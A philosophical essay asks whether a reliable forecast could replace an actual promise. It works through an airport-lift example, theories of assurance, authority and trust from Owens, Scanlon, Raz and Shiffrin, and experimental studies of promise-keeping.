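# The value of commitments: do they depend on being actually made?

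## What it means to make a commitment, and what could stand in for one

People make a commitment when they bind themselves to another person, a plan, a cause or a way of life. Philosophers have studied commitment mostly through promising, which seems to create an obligation, and through consent, which seems to make permissible an act that would otherwise wrong someone. They have often asked how these acts can have such effects. A related question is how much the acts are worth, and whether their worth lies in the acts themselves or in something that usually comes with them. For example, people who promise to do something will probably do it, but a good enough forecaster could have predicted that without any promise.

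Suppose that Ana needs a lift to the airport on Friday morning, and that Ben has a car. A forecaster who is right 99 times in 100 knows what Ben will do. Four possible facts about Ben are easy to confuse here:

- Ben will drive her.
- Ben will promise to drive her.
- Ben would promise to drive her if she asked.
- Ben has promised to drive her.

Any one of these can hold while the other three fail. Ben may be going to the airport anyway and be happy to take a passenger, but refuse on principle to make promises. He may be about to offer Ana a promise tonight, but he resents being asked and would refuse if she asked him, and on Friday he will sleep through his alarm. He may be ready to promise if she asks, but she never asks and takes the train. He may have promised last week but now regret it, and he would refuse if she asked today and will not turn up.

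Ben has made an *actual commitment* only if he has promised. If he hasn't promised but would if asked, that is a *hypothetical commitment*. A forecast that he will promise is only a *predicted commitment*, even if it is accurate. A forecast that he will drive is about what he will do and need not involve a commitment.

High confidence about one of these facts does not carry over to the others. Suppose the forecaster puts the chance that Ben would promise if asked at 0.99, and Ben keeps nine promises in ten. The chance that a request from Ana leads to a promise that Ben then keeps is 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89. If she doesn't ask, the 0.99 is a poor guide to whether he will drive on Friday. Similarly, a forecast of 0.99 that Ben will drive doesn't settle whether he owes her the drive. If he stays in bed, the forecast has failed, but whether he has wronged Ana depends on what happened between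 them beforehand.

### Kinds of commitment

In English, "commitment" can refer to quite different things. Michael (2022), in *The Philosophy and Psychology of Commitment*, lists a woman who has committed to collecting someone at the airport, a man who has decided on the cinema over the theatre, and a birdwatcher who spends a lot of time and money on the hobby. He adds two colleagues who smoke together every afternoon. They never agreed to do it, but one of them knows that the other expects her, and she feels obliged to show up.

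The man bound for the cinema has a bare intention. The same book summarises the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, on which an intention ends deliberation so that planning can start. The intention has to be fairly robust to do this, because the man's decision would be useless if he reopened the whole question when he had to pick a metro line. He may still drop the plan if he learns that the line is shut. If he drops it for no good reason, he is at worst irrational, since he doesn't owe it to anyone to go.

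Predicting that one will do something creates different obligations from committing to do it. Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, imagines a speaker whose friend wants company at an anti-war demonstration and needs to know whether to hold a seat on the coach. The speaker has not decided, but predicts that he will go and tells the friend that it is reasonable to rely on this. He now owes the friend sincerity, decent grounds for the prediction, and a warning if things change, but he does not owe attendance. If he then decides to go and announces his decision, he may commit himself to going, but he can prevent this by adding that he isn't promising. The friend can still rely on him, and he has no obligation to attend. A prediction can't be qualified in the same way, because adding "but don't count on it" weakens the prediction itself.

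Watson (2010), in *Promises, reasons, and normative powers*, quotes a standard definition from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz: to promise is to communicate an intention to take on an obligation by that very communication. The speaker who says he isn't promising does not communicate that intention. It also follows from the definition that nobody can promise by accident. Owens borrows a case from Elizabeth Anscombe in which a man goes through a wedding believing that it is a rehearsal and that the woman beside him is standing in for his fiancée. He has behaved exactly like someone binding himself, but Owens thinks he is plainly free to marry his fiancée the next day. The lawyer Patrick Atiyah disagreed about the principle, holding that a promise is valid whenever a person's behaviour reasonably indicates an intention to be bound.

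*Consent* changes what others may do. *Consent and Normativity* describes one person's valid consent as making another person's impermissible act permissible. For example, a patient who agrees to an examination makes it permissible for the doctor to perform it.

A *resolution* is an intention meant to withstand temptation. Bruxvoort (2023), in *Resolution and Resolve*, distinguishes resolutions from intentions that people can revise on a whim, and gives running ultramarathons and writing books as examples of what calls for a resolution. On Richard Holton's account, which Liberman examines in *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016), a resolution pairs an intention to act with a second intention about the first, and the pair keeps temptation from changing the person's judgment. Liberman objects that temptation can weaken the second intention as easily as the first. Liberman also notes that philosophers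 dispute whether people can make promises to themselves, which is how many people think of resolutions. Some hold that we have no moral obligations to ourselves. Others worry that the person who made such a promise could cancel it at will.

Philosophers use *personal commitment* to mean something larger, in which a person takes up an end, a partner or a cause as her own. Chang (2013), in *Commitment, Reasons, and the Will*, calls the kind typical of romantic love "internal", and it needs no audience. It differs from the birdwatcher's enthusiasm, which may be only a strong and lasting motivation, because the person has bound herself and must take that into account in her later choices.

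*Precommitment* means binding oneself in advance to a later action, often by changing the available options or their consequences. If Ben gives a friend £200 to keep unless Ben drives Ana on Friday, staying in bed that day will cost him £200, whatever he intends by then and whether or not he owes Ana anything. Game theorists, especially Thomas Schelling, have used this idea the most.

### Normative powers

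Promising and consenting seem to share a mechanism, which philosophers since the 1970s have called a *normative power*. This is the ability to change what people owe one another, or may do, by an act meant to change it. Murphy (2025), in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise*, traces the phrase to a 1972 exchange between Raz and Neil MacCormick. Raz was generalising from law. People alter their legal position in many ways, for instance by moving house or by assaulting someone, but nobody would say that the assailant was exercising a legal power. Someone who signs a will is exercising one, because people standardly sign wills only to bring about the legal result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) reproduces a later definition, in which Raz adds that people have this ability because it is desirable that they should.

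Making a commitment is usually understood as changing what people owe or are entitled to by say-so. Lewinsohn (2024), in *The 'natural unintelligibility' of normative powers*, lists the stock examples of such acts: promising, granting permission, giving property away, issuing commands, waiving claims and forgiving. Raz said that these acts have their effects "normatively and not causally". If Ana's sister talks Ben into promising, she helps bring about his obligation, but only by causing him to promise, whereas his promise creates the obligation directly. But an act can create an obligation directly without being an exercise of a normative power. H. A. Prichard pointed out that people seem to be obliged to soothe someone whose feelings they have hurt, and fathers to feed their children, though neither obligation is created by say-so.

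Chang (2020), in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, argues that exercising a normative power is special because of what the person wills, which is that things be a certain way *by way of that very willing*. Promising and consenting seem to need an audience that understands what is going on, but forgiving may not. A dying woman alone in a hospital room can forgive an enemy who may already be dead, and so give herself a reason to see him differently.

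Enoch (2011), in *Giving Practical Reasons*, distinguishes epistemic, merely triggering and robust ways of giving someone a reason. If Ana shows Ben that the trains have stopped, she gives him a reason epistemically, by revealing a reason to help her that he already had. If she misses the last train, she merely triggers a reason, by changing the facts so that his standing reason to help stranded friends now applies to her. If she asks him for a lift, she gives him a reason robustly, by asking.

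Theorists compare promising with consenting because consent seems much less mysterious. David Hume likened creating an obligation by an act of will to transubstantiation. Shiffrin (2007), in *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism*, replies that consent does something similar every day. A tenant who lets a worker into her apartment permits what would otherwise be a trespass just by conveying her will, without first changing anything else, and few people find this baffling. A person who controlled her own body and home but could never share that control would be unable to form close relationships, so any credible right of autonomy has to include the power to consent. Shiffrin hopes to show that it must also include the power to promise, but admits that this is harder to argue.

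Consent still mainly gives permission, often only for the present, whereas a promise mainly creates an obligation about the future. The person who consents can usually withdraw that consent, but the power to release someone from a promise belongs to the person who received it. A person can also give one without giving the other. In *Promises and Consent*, Heir (2025) describes a guest who promises to stay for dinner until ten but gets up to leave at nine. She is breaking her promise, but her host may not lock the door to stop her. Similarly, Ben's promise to drive does not entitle Ana to take his keys if he refuses.

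Philosophers still dispute whether normative powers exist outside law and custom. *Who believes in robust normative powers?* (2026) ties these powers closely to familiar practices but still treats their possibility as contentious. Murphy objects that Raz infers "we have this power" from "it would be good if we had this power". Legislators may reason that way when they decide what rules to make, but he thinks moral theorists may not. In his example, two neighbours, Bert and Kurt, agree on a Sunday to trade a day's work each. That evening, before either has done anything, Kurt learns that his nephew can help him instead, and he calls the deal off. Bert is no worse off than he was that morning, and Murphy sees no sense in which it would be desirable *for both of them* that Kurt be bound. He argues that both the benefits and the force of binding promises come from the general practice. Lewinsohn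 makes the stronger claim that a rational and informed person could not even make a promise without conventional rules that give certain words or signatures their significance. But even if promising depends on convention, the convention attaches the obligation to something that people say or do, so this dependence would not by itself make a forecast equivalent to a promise.

### The goods of commitment

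Five goods recur in writing on commitment. The most familiar is *assurance*, justified confidence about what another person will do, which lets Ana skip booking a taxi. Owens argues that people also want *authority*, the right to decide what another person must do. Because Ben has promised, Ana can hold him to the drive or let him off. Owens calls the interest in having that right the authority interest and separates it from any interest in knowing what Ben will do. A third good is *permission*. If Ben tells Ana that she may take the car herself, her taking it is no longer theft. Commitments may also bring *new reasons*. Chang holds that committing to a partner can give a person reasons that the partner's merits alone did not supply. The last good is *strategic advantage*, the benefit a person gets from how others respond to their being bound. In an example of Michael's, a taxi driver carries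 passengers before they pay because they are committed to paying afterwards.

We can ask of each of these goods whether the act of committing is part of what produces it, or only the usual evidence or cause of something else that does. If all the value of Ben's promise lies in his willingness to drive, the promise is evidence of a willingness he already had, which Ana could have learned of from the forecaster. If the value lies in Ana's confidence, the promise is a cause, and anything else that made her equally confident, on equally good grounds, would serve as well. Pruss (2022), in *Normative powers*, describes a third possibility for obligation, in which uttering the promise is partly constitutive of being obligated, so that without the utterance there would be no such obligation.

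Many normative principles fit a schema from Chang's discussion of them, "If ______, then this person has a reason to act". MacCormick filled the blank with the expectations and reliance that the promisor induces. In a principle about promising as such, the promise itself fills the blank. A forecast that Ben will promise, or the fact that he would, does not satisfy the condition that he has promised, though it might help to satisfy some other condition.

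One way to test whether a good depends on a promise is to remove the promise from the example and see whether the good remains. This test works only if nothing else supplies a similar good. For example, Ben may owe Ana a lift because she drove him to the airport in March. She then has a claim on him without a promise, but the claim comes from the favor she did him. Neither his willingness to promise nor anyone's prediction of that willingness helped create it.

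## Assurance: is a reliable forecast as good as a promise?

If Ben promises Ana a lift to the airport, she can stop worrying about how to get there. Many philosophers think that promises matter because they give people this assurance, and that breaking one is wrong because it lets down someone who was counting on it. Owens says that, on such theories, promises serve an "information interest", an interest in knowing what will happen. But people can learn what will happen in other ways, and a good enough forecaster might tell Ana more than Ben can.

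### Hume, Thomson and Scanlon on promising

David Hume held that people invented promising because they needed one another's help. He thought most people were too selfish to do much for a stranger without expecting something back, and he didn't trust them to be grateful. A man who works for his neighbour in the hope of getting help in return can expect to be disappointed. It won't help much if the neighbour says he intends to return the favour, because the man has little reason to believe him. So people adopted a form of words that puts the speaker's reputation at stake. Everyone gains from this practice, which gives them a selfish motive for keeping their promises, and Hume thought a moral motive develops later.

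Hume wrote, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that people who had never lived in society could not make promises to one another even if they could read each other's thoughts. So he did not think knowing someone's mind amounts to having their promise. But he also thought people need promises because they can't otherwise count on one another, so people who could read minds would presumably need them less.

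Judith Jarvis Thomson treated a promise as an invitation to rely on the promisor, which means both believing that he will do what he promised and planning around it. The Stanford Encyclopedia classes hers as a reliance view, on which a broken promise wrongs the other person only if she loses something by it. On that view, if Ben promised Ana a lift but she never believed him and booked a taxi, he does not wrong her by staying in bed.

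T. M. Scanlon objected to the idea that breaking a promise is wrong because it damages a valuable practice. If Ben leaves Ana stranded, he wrongs Ana, not everybody who benefits from promising. Scanlon tried to explain this without appealing to a practice at all. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), a set of course notes, describes his approach as deriving the duty to keep promises from general moral limits on deceiving people. The most important of his principles is Principle F, for "fidelity". Applied to the airport example, it tells Ben to drive Ana, unless she lets him off or he has some special justification, when six conditions hold:

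1. Ben deliberately leads Ana to expect that he will drive her unless she agrees otherwise.
2. He knows that she wants to be sure of it.
3. He is trying to make her sure, and has good reason to think that he has succeeded.
4. Ana knows that he has these beliefs and intentions.
5. Ben means her to know this, and knows that she does.
6. Ana knows that he knows it and means her to.

The second condition excludes threats. If Ben tells Ana that he will come to her party whether she likes it or not, he has led her to expect him, but he has no duty to go. Roth argues in *Intention, Expectation, and Promissory Obligation* that any plausible account of promising must rule out such unwelcome promises. The last three conditions ensure that nothing is hidden between Ben and Ana.

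Scanlon did not require Ana to lose anything, because he thought people care about assurance for its own sake, even when they can't act on it. For example, someone who could neither prevent nor prepare for a dreadful event may still want to know that it won't happen.

### The substitution argument

If promises matter because of the assurance they give, it seems that a forecast could replace them:

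1. A promise is valuable for the assurance it gives.
2. An accurate forecast gives the same assurance.
3. Therefore, an accurate forecast has the same value as a promise.

The conclusion follows only if assurance is the *whole* value of a promise. If a promise has other value too, a forecast could give as much assurance and still be worth less. The second premise requires the forecast to be about whether Ben will drive, since a forecast that he will promise leaves open whether he'll keep his word. The forecast must also be favourable. If a forecaster correctly puts the chance of a lift at 50%, Ana has an accurate belief about Ben but no assurance.

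With those qualifications, a forecast can be worth more to Ana than a promise. Suppose missing her flight would cost her £300 and a taxi costs £25. Ben keeps nine promises in ten. If she has only his promise, relying on him costs her 0.1 × £300 = £30 on average, so she should book the taxi. Now suppose Ben has promised nothing, but the forecaster says he will drive her, and 99 in 100 such forecasts about Ben have come true. Relying on him now costs her 0.01 × £300 = £3 on average, so she can do without the taxi.

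The accuracy figure Ana uses matters. Suppose that Ben gives someone a lift on only one Friday in twenty, and that the forecaster is right 99% of the time both when he does and when he doesn't. Over 2,000 Fridays, Ben drives on 100, and the forecaster correctly predicts 99 of these but also wrongly predicts a lift on 19 of the other 1,900. So when the forecaster predicts a lift, Ben gives one only 99 times in 118, or about 84% of the time. Relying on that forecast would cost Ana about £48 on average, and Ben's promise would be the better guide.

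So the substitution argument is right about Ana's travel plans, provided the forecast is good enough and she has access to it. Hume's selfish strangers could also have used such a forecaster to decide whom to help. But Ana may want more from a promise than a sound basis for her plans.

### Expectations that bind nobody

Immanuel Kant is said to have taken his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours in Königsberg set their clocks by it. If so, they relied on him and had excellent grounds for expecting him. But he would have wronged nobody by staying in one afternoon to finish a book, even though their clocks might have been inaccurate as a result. Thomson and Scanlon can both accept this, because Kant never invited his neighbours to rely on him and wasn't trying to assure them of anything. The neighbours had about as much confidence in his walk as a promise could have given them, but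 they had no right to insist that he take it.

Owens's examples are harder for these theories to explain, because the speaker does set out to give an assurance. In the demonstration case from the previous section, a man predicts that he will march. Suppose Saturday's newspapers then convince him that the war is justified. He doesn't have to march, but if he doesn't warn his friend, he may owe something for the empty seat on the coach, perhaps a donation to the anti-war movement. Owens agrees with Scanlon that this compensation should leave the friend as well off as if he had never expected the man to come, which may be less well off than if the man had come.

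In another of Owens's examples, a woman and a man are invited to the same party, and she will enjoy it only if he stays away. He tells her that he would love to go, but his doctor has said that the side effects of a vaccine will keep him in bed for the next 48 hours. This may reassure her more than a decision to stay home would, because people change their minds and he seems to have no choice. If the doctor is wrong, the man is free to go to the party, and at most he should let her know that he is coming. If he had instead told her that he intended to stay away, he might well have had a duty to do so, even though she would have had less reason to be confident that he would.

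Someone who thinks that promises serve only our interest in information has to explain this difference. They could say that people would share much less information if they had to make all their predictions come true. Owens accepts that this would explain why predictions don't bind, but it doesn't explain why statements of intention sometimes do. A man who predicts that he will decide to march presents his marching as just as much under his control as a man who has already decided does, so control doesn't explain the difference. Another explanation is that the man who only predicts has left the matter open. But if his prediction already makes it reasonable for his friend to save the seat, the friend learns little more when he makes up his mind.

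Principle F makes an exception if the other person agrees to let the speaker off. Owens constructs a prediction with the same exception, since one might think that predictions fail to bind because they lack it. A man knows he finds it hard to defy a friend who is campaigning against chlorine in the water supply. He predicts that he'll give in and come to the friend's demonstration, so long as the friend still wants him to. He may say this to reassure the friend, with neither hiding anything from the other. Then he meets an even more imposing person who supports chlorination, and he stays at home. Owens thinks he has broken no obligation.

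### Warnings, acknowledgements and the reluctant promisor

Scanlon held that any duty to make a prediction come true derives from a duty to protect others from loss, and that a timely warning is enough to fulfil it. If Ben has only predicted that he'll drive Ana, he can ring her on Thursday night to say that he won't. But on Scanlon's view, someone who states an intention under the conditions of Principle F has to act on it, unless he warned the listener when he stated it that he might change his mind.

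Owens tests this with a case from the legal scholar Charles Fried. A man sells a house but keeps the empty plot next door, and tells the buyer that he means to build himself a home there. Several years later he sells the plot to someone who builds a petrol station on it. Owens thinks the seller need not have wronged the buyer if he was sincere and nobody took him to be promising, and that it would be unfair to hold him to his plan just because he forgot to add a disclaimer. But the example isn't decisive, because the buyer could insist that anyone who says such a thing while selling a house is in effect promising.

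Scanlon also explained what the words "I promise" add. A person who promises acknowledges that it would be wrong not to do what he has said. This makes the listener more confident, and under Principle F her greater confidence strengthens his duty. Scanlon called this a "moral multiplier". If Ben instead says that he firmly intends to drive Ana but isn't promising, he shows that he feels free to change his mind, and the duty disappears.

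Owens replies with the case of a promisor who hates to be bound. Suppose that Ben is happy to say that he'll drive Ana but resents being under an obligation to anyone. Ana knows this. She thinks there is a 95% chance that he'll come if she accepts his statement of intention, but an 85% chance if she makes him promise, because his resentment may then lead him to back out over some small obstacle. If she insists and he gives in, he has still made a valid promise. But the promise has made her *less* confident that he'll come, so the multiplier can't explain why it binds him.

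The amount of assurance can't explain why Ben's promise binds him and his statement doesn't, because the statement gives Ana more assurance. A defender of Scanlon therefore needs to do more than say that 85% is enough assurance for Principle F to apply to the promise in the ordinary way, without any multiplier.

Owens also asks what promising would be for among decent people, who already give proper weight to one another's interests. Such people could coordinate without promises. One of them could tell his neighbour that his parents brought him up to return favours, and she could plan around that prediction. An explicit acknowledgement of duty wouldn't make her much more confident, since she already expects him to act decently. Yet promises don't seem to lose their point among decent people or between friends. Owens concludes that people want something from promises besides information, namely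 authority over what the promisor must do. In effect, he accepts that a forecast can give the same assurance as a promise, and uses this to argue that assurance can't be the whole value of a promise. He leaves open whether promising could survive if promises were generally a poor guide to what people would do.

Expectation theories also face an older objection. Ana's obvious reason for trusting Ben's promise is that he now has an obligation to keep it. But if he has the obligation only because she trusts him, it can't be her reason to start trusting him. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that an established practice of promising could give her that initial confidence, but that Scanlon wanted to do without such a practice. A forecaster could also give it to her, but then her confidence would come from the forecaster, and Principle F applies only if Ben produces it.

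People can also be obligated to keep promises that nobody expects them to keep. Scanlon describes a borrower who has broken so many promises that his friend, the lender, doesn't believe he'll repay the money, but accepts his promise to avoid humiliating him. It seems the borrower should still repay the loan. But borrowing money might create a debt even without a promise. A promise to a dying person avoids that complication. By the time the promisor has to act, the other person has died and no longer expects anything, but many people think the promisor should still keep his word.

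### Experiments on promises and expectations

Economists have studied whether people keep a promise because they gave their word or because they don't want to disappoint someone who expects them to keep it. These motives are hard to tell apart because a promise usually raises expectations.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated a promise from the confidence it creates by switching people's partners. In his experiment, 192 students in Jena played eight rounds of a game in pairs. The partners first exchanged short messages, and 79% of them promised to cooperate. The computer then picked one of the two to decide how to share some money. The decider could keep €14 and leave the other player with nothing, or take €10 and give the other a five-in-six chance of €12. Before the decision, Vanberg gave half of the deciders a new partner. The deciders knew about the switch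 and could read their new partner's earlier messages, but the recipients did not know whether their partner had changed. A recipient who had received a promise therefore had the same grounds for confidence whether or not the decider had made it.

Deciders who had made a promise cooperated 73% of the time if they kept the same partner, but only 54% of the time if they had a new partner who had received a promise from another player. The two groups had similar beliefs about what their partners expected, averaging 0.80 and 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Deciders with new partners cooperated at almost the same rate whether the partner had received a promise from someone else (54%) or not (52%).

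This result also complicates the substitution argument. Vanberg switched partners at random, so the gap between 73% and 54% suggests that having promised their current partner made deciders more likely to cooperate. An accurate forecaster would have given the two groups of recipients different odds. Ana can learn from a private forecast how likely Ben is to drive her, but getting him to promise may make him more likely to do it.

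Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, suspected that Vanberg had missed part of the effect, because people might care about disappointing others mainly when their own promise has raised the others' hopes. To test this, they kept partners together and varied expectations by other means. In their game, 280 students in Los Angeles could send a message and later decide how much to pay their partner. Between the message and the payment, the partners learned whether a random device was reliable, giving the payer a five-in-six chance of being able to pay, or unreliable, giving a one-in-six chance. Each payer chose an amount for each case, assuming payment would be possible. A partner facing the unreliable device had good reason to expect little, although the promise was the same.

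Payers who had promised gave an average of $7.08 with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one, a small but statistically significant difference. Ederer and Stremitzer found no significant difference between the devices for payers who had sent only empty chat or no message. However, they did not assign the promises at random, and people who make promises may be more sensitive to expectations than people who don't. Ederer and Stremitzer point out a similar structure in the common-law doctrine of promissory estoppel, under which someone who has lost money by relying on another person has a claim only if that person's promise led her to rely.

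*Promises, Expectations & Causation* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2018) varied both factors at once. It repeated Vanberg's game with 192 students in Rome, who were told that the chance of a switch was either 25% or 75%. Recipients of promises expected less at the higher chance. When a switch was likely, 58% of promisors who kept their original partner cooperated, against 28% of those given a new partner to whom someone else had made a promise. When a switch was unlikely, the figures were 51% and 47%, which did not differ significantly. Higher expectations therefore did not lead to more cooperation among promisors who kept their partner. The experiment partly supports Vanberg's explanation, but does not support the idea that people keep their own promises because of the expectations they have raised.

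A promise may have little effect if it never reaches the other person. Schwartz, Spires and Young (2018), in *Why do people keep their promises?*, varied whether the experimenters delivered promises, and found that only delivered promises affected behaviour. Promises that arrived after the recipient had decided whether to trust the sender had some effect, but less than those that arrived before. This suggests that neither the wish to match actions to words nor the wish to repay trust won by a promise fully explains why people keep their promises.

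These experiments measure what motivates people, not what they owe. In Vanberg's game, 27% of the deciders who had promised and still had the same partner took the €14 anyway. That doesn't show that they had no obligation to keep their promises. Even if guilt about disappointing others explained every kept promise, a person who felt no guilt could still be obliged to keep his.

Studies of moral judgement bear more directly on obligation. Bonalumi, Michael and Heintz, in *Perceiving commitments*, asked whether people see a commitment where nobody has made a promise. In their first study, 364 people read about two friends, Beth and Ashley, who argue about when to leave for the seaside. Ashley wants to pick Beth up at seven, but Beth prefers nine. Later Beth changes her mind and messages Ashley that she'll be ready at seven, but Ashley oversleeps and arrives at nine. In one version Ashley never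 receives the message, in another she reads it but doesn't reply, and in a third she replies that she will come at seven.

The participants then rated how wrongly Ashley had behaved. When the researchers ranked all the answers from mildest to harshest, the average position was about 110 if Ashley never got the message, 213 if she read it silently, and 233 if she replied. The last two did not differ significantly. The result was similar in a second study, in which a colleague reads an email asking her to bring data to a workshop and then doesn't bring it. A third study, about an office party, did not fit the pattern, possibly because many participants misunderstood the story. The pattern returned in a fourth study, which used photographs in which the characters make eye contact.

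If these judgements are right, an expectation can sometimes commit a person without a promise, as long as both sides know about it. Consulting a forecaster without Ben's knowledge would not be enough for Ana, because Ben would be in the same position as Ashley when the message never arrived. Kant's neighbours might have a stronger claim if they had told him they set their clocks by his walk and he had nodded.

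Bonalumi and colleagues take no position on whether such commitments really bind, and their stories allow other explanations. Ashley had insisted earlier that she would come at seven, so participants may have thought that Beth was accepting an offer. They may also have blamed Ashley and the silent colleague for not warning anyone. Owens and Scanlon both think that a person who has merely predicted what he will do should give a warning if his plans change. To find out whether people think that silence can create a duty to *perform*, researchers would need a version in which Ashley reads the message and replies that evening that she is still not coming until nine.

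## Authority and trust: what changes hands when a promise is made

Once Ben has promised Ana a lift on Friday, she, and no longer he, decides whether he has to drive her. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart wrote in 1955 that a promise gives its recipient a "temporary authority" over the promisor (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Owens thinks that promising exists because it serves the authority interest. Grotius, Pufendorf and Locke also treated a promise as a transfer, but as far as Owens knows, they never explained exactly why people make such transfers. He doesn't claim that everyone who accepts a promise wants authority. A daughter, for example, may accept her mother's promise of a sewing machine she doesn't want, just to avoid giving offence.

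### The lift home

Owens's main example is a promise of a lift home. Suppose the driver later learns that his passenger is in poor shape and would benefit from the long walk. If he had only told her that he intended to drive her, he might now reasonably change his mind, even though she would be disappointed. But he promised, so he has to drive her if she asks him to, and Owens holds that she may ask for any reason, good or bad. Owens accepts that breaking a promise is sometimes right, but he thinks breaking a valid one always wrongs the person who received it.

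Imagine a forecaster who is never wrong about what anyone will do. Suppose the driver has promised nothing and will leave without his passenger once he hears about her health. The forecaster can tell her this at lunchtime, and she can change into better shoes, but she can't require the driver to take her. If he is going to take her, the forecaster can tell her that too, but she still has no say in the matter, because he wouldn't wrong her by leaving without her.

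Having authority over something is different from controlling it. Owens describes a smoker who thinks he ought to give up but knows he probably won't. The smoker still wants the decision to be his, and would object if someone else claimed the right to make it. In the same way, a passenger may value her right to a lift even if she doubts that the driver will turn up. Owens also explains why people would trade authority. Whether the passenger should wait at the office depends on whether the driver decides to take her. Someone who cares about making her own decisions will want a say over the actions those decisions depend on, and may give up some freedom in less important matters to get it.

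Owens may make this authority too strong. Bennett (2015), in *A Review of David Owens, Shaping the Normative Landscape*, discusses a man who has promised to have lunch with a friend. Someone he has been pursuing for months then invites him to lunch at the same time, and both the friend and this other person are about to leave town. Owens thinks the promise is meant to stop the man from even considering the second lunch. Bennett points out that the man could ask his friend to change the date, and doubts that he must give in if she refuses unreasonably. But even if there are limits to what the friend may insist on, the man has to ask her first.

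### Binding, accepting and releasing

The authority interest explains why Ben owes Ana the drive and not just a warning. If he could meet his obligation by ringing her on Thursday night to cancel, he would still decide whether he had to drive, and she would only have a right to be told. He can hand that decision to her only by giving up the option to cancel with a warning.

This account also explains why promises bind only people who mean to be bound. Ana's new authority comes from Ben's authority over his own life. If he could lose that authority without choosing to, other people would not be respecting it, so Owens concludes that Ben can transfer it only by exercising it. In a later paper, *Promising without intending*, Owens (2008) argues that a promisor needs to communicate only an intention to take on the obligation, not an intention to do what was promised. If he is right, Ben can sincerely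 promise Ana a lift on Friday without telling her anything about what he intends to do that day.

Ana also has to accept the promise. She may prefer to refuse, perhaps because she doesn't want to owe Ben gratitude. Owens contrasts this with compensation. If Ben carelessly dents Ana's bicycle, she gets a claim against him even if neither of them wanted her to have one. She can waive the claim, but she can't avoid having to decide whether to. Shiffrin thinks that a promise binds unless the other person rejects it, provided that she has an easy chance to do so. In a case from Passi's *Promising by Normative Assurance* (2023), a boss tells a subordinate that he promises to have sex with her if she ever changes her mind. Passi argues that she must be able to turn down the offer itself, not just excuse him from carrying it out. An employee may not find it easy to reject her boss, so under Shiffrin's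 proviso her silence need not make the promise binding.

Releasing someone from a promise is different from refusing it. If Ana accepts Ben's promise and later lets him off, she may still be grateful that he left the decision to her. A harder case for Owens is a smoker who makes the only tobacconist in town promise never to sell him cigarettes again, even if he later begs for them. This promise seems to give the smoker no authority at all, since he can't release the tobacconist from it. Owens replies that most people would find it hard to say whether the tobacconist wrongs the smoker by giving in, and that his theory explains why, since it is unclear whether the tobacconist should respect the smoker's earlier decision to quit or his present wish to smoke.

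### Raz and Shiffrin on the power to promise

Raz and Shiffrin agree with Owens that people exercise a normative power when they promise, but they give different accounts of why the power is worth having. Raz thinks it gives people more control over their lives. They can close off some options to open up others, such as joint projects that need everyone to stay committed. On his account, Ben's promise gives him a reason to drive Ana and also a reason not to act on most of the considerations against it, such as wanting to sleep in. Raz called the second kind of reason "exclusionary". According to *Promises as protected reasons* (Faggion, 2025), Raz held in a late work that the point of promising is to give the other person *normative* assurance that the promisor will perform. A perfect forecast would not give Ben any of this control or exclude any of his reasons for staying in bed, even if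 it correctly implied that he wouldn't act on them.

Shiffrin argues that people need the power to promise in order to have close relationships on equal terms. She imagines two friends considering a joint undertaking, such as moving to a particular city. One badly wants to go, but only if the other comes too. The other is inclined to go but has attractive alternatives, and will know more about them later. If neither could make promises, the keener friend might protect herself by dropping the plan. She might offer favours to make moving more attractive, or make it harder for her friend to stay. Or she might keep arguing until they were both sick of the subject. A promise from the less eager friend would end the argument, because that friend would no longer be entitled to decide solely on the merits of the move.

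A perfect forecaster could prevent much of this trouble too. If the keener friend knew that the other would come whatever she did, she would have no reason to bribe or pester her. But the forecaster might predict that the other friend will come only if the favours continue. The keener friend would then know exactly which favours she had to do, but the friendship would be no more equal than before.

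Shiffrin also thinks that something would be missing even if the news were good. Without a promise, the keener friend remains a bystander to the other's decision. When she says "I'm moving", she states her own decision, but when she says "we're moving", she is partly predicting what someone else will do. Shiffrin says the friend would have "merely reliable information", however certain it was. A promise gives her authority over both halves of the plan. Shiffrin sees something similar in young children, who ask for promises even from devoted parents. Parents decide most of what happens to their children, and a promise gives the children a small share of that power. An accurate forecast of a trip to the zoo would not give a child any more power over it.

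It is less clear whether ideal people would need to make promises. *Normative Uncertainty and Normative Powers* (2020) describes a world of superbeings and suggests that normative powers may be a response to the ways we fall short of them, at least if reason and justice always settle what to do. A perfect forecaster wouldn't turn us into superbeings, since it could tell Ana what Ben will do but not what justice requires of him. Shiffrin would deny that promising makes up for a defect. She thinks people need it because they are separate and want different things, and she doesn't consider that unfortunate.

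### Promising as an invitation to trust

Friedrich and Southwood (2011), in *Promises and Trust*, defend the Trust View. On this view, someone who makes a promise invites another person to trust him to do something. If she accepts the invitation, or at least doesn't reject it, he is obligated not to betray the trust he invited. Their main example is Albert, who has been unfaithful to his wife, Berta, and promises to be faithful from now on.

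Berta can be confident about how Albert will behave without trusting him. She might expect him to be faithful only because the law punishes serial infidelity with death, or because most of the couple's property is in her name. Friedrich and Southwood say this would not be trust, which requires her to have some faith in his character and to care whether he is faithful. They also think she can accept his invitation to trust him without being convinced that he will be faithful. She might tell him that she expects him to stray again but will give him one last chance, and his promise would still bind him.

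The Trust View explains why a warning isn't enough. If Albert tells Berta in advance about his next affair, he proves that he didn't deserve the trust he asked for. Friedrich and Southwood contrast this with two prisoners who each invite the other to rely on his help in an escape. Each knows that the other has strong selfish reasons to cooperate, and neither cares about the other's character. If one says he is backing out, and the other hasn't yet relied on him, the other can't insist that he go through with it. Each can predict fairly well what the other will do, but neither has invited the other's trust.

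Suppose a perfect forecaster tells Berta that Albert will be faithful, out of love and not fear. She now has good grounds for faith in his character, at least in this respect, and at least as much reason to be confident as if he had promised. But Albert hasn't acknowledged what his faithfulness means to her or asked her to trust him again. After an affair, she may care about that acknowledgment and request as much as about what he does next.

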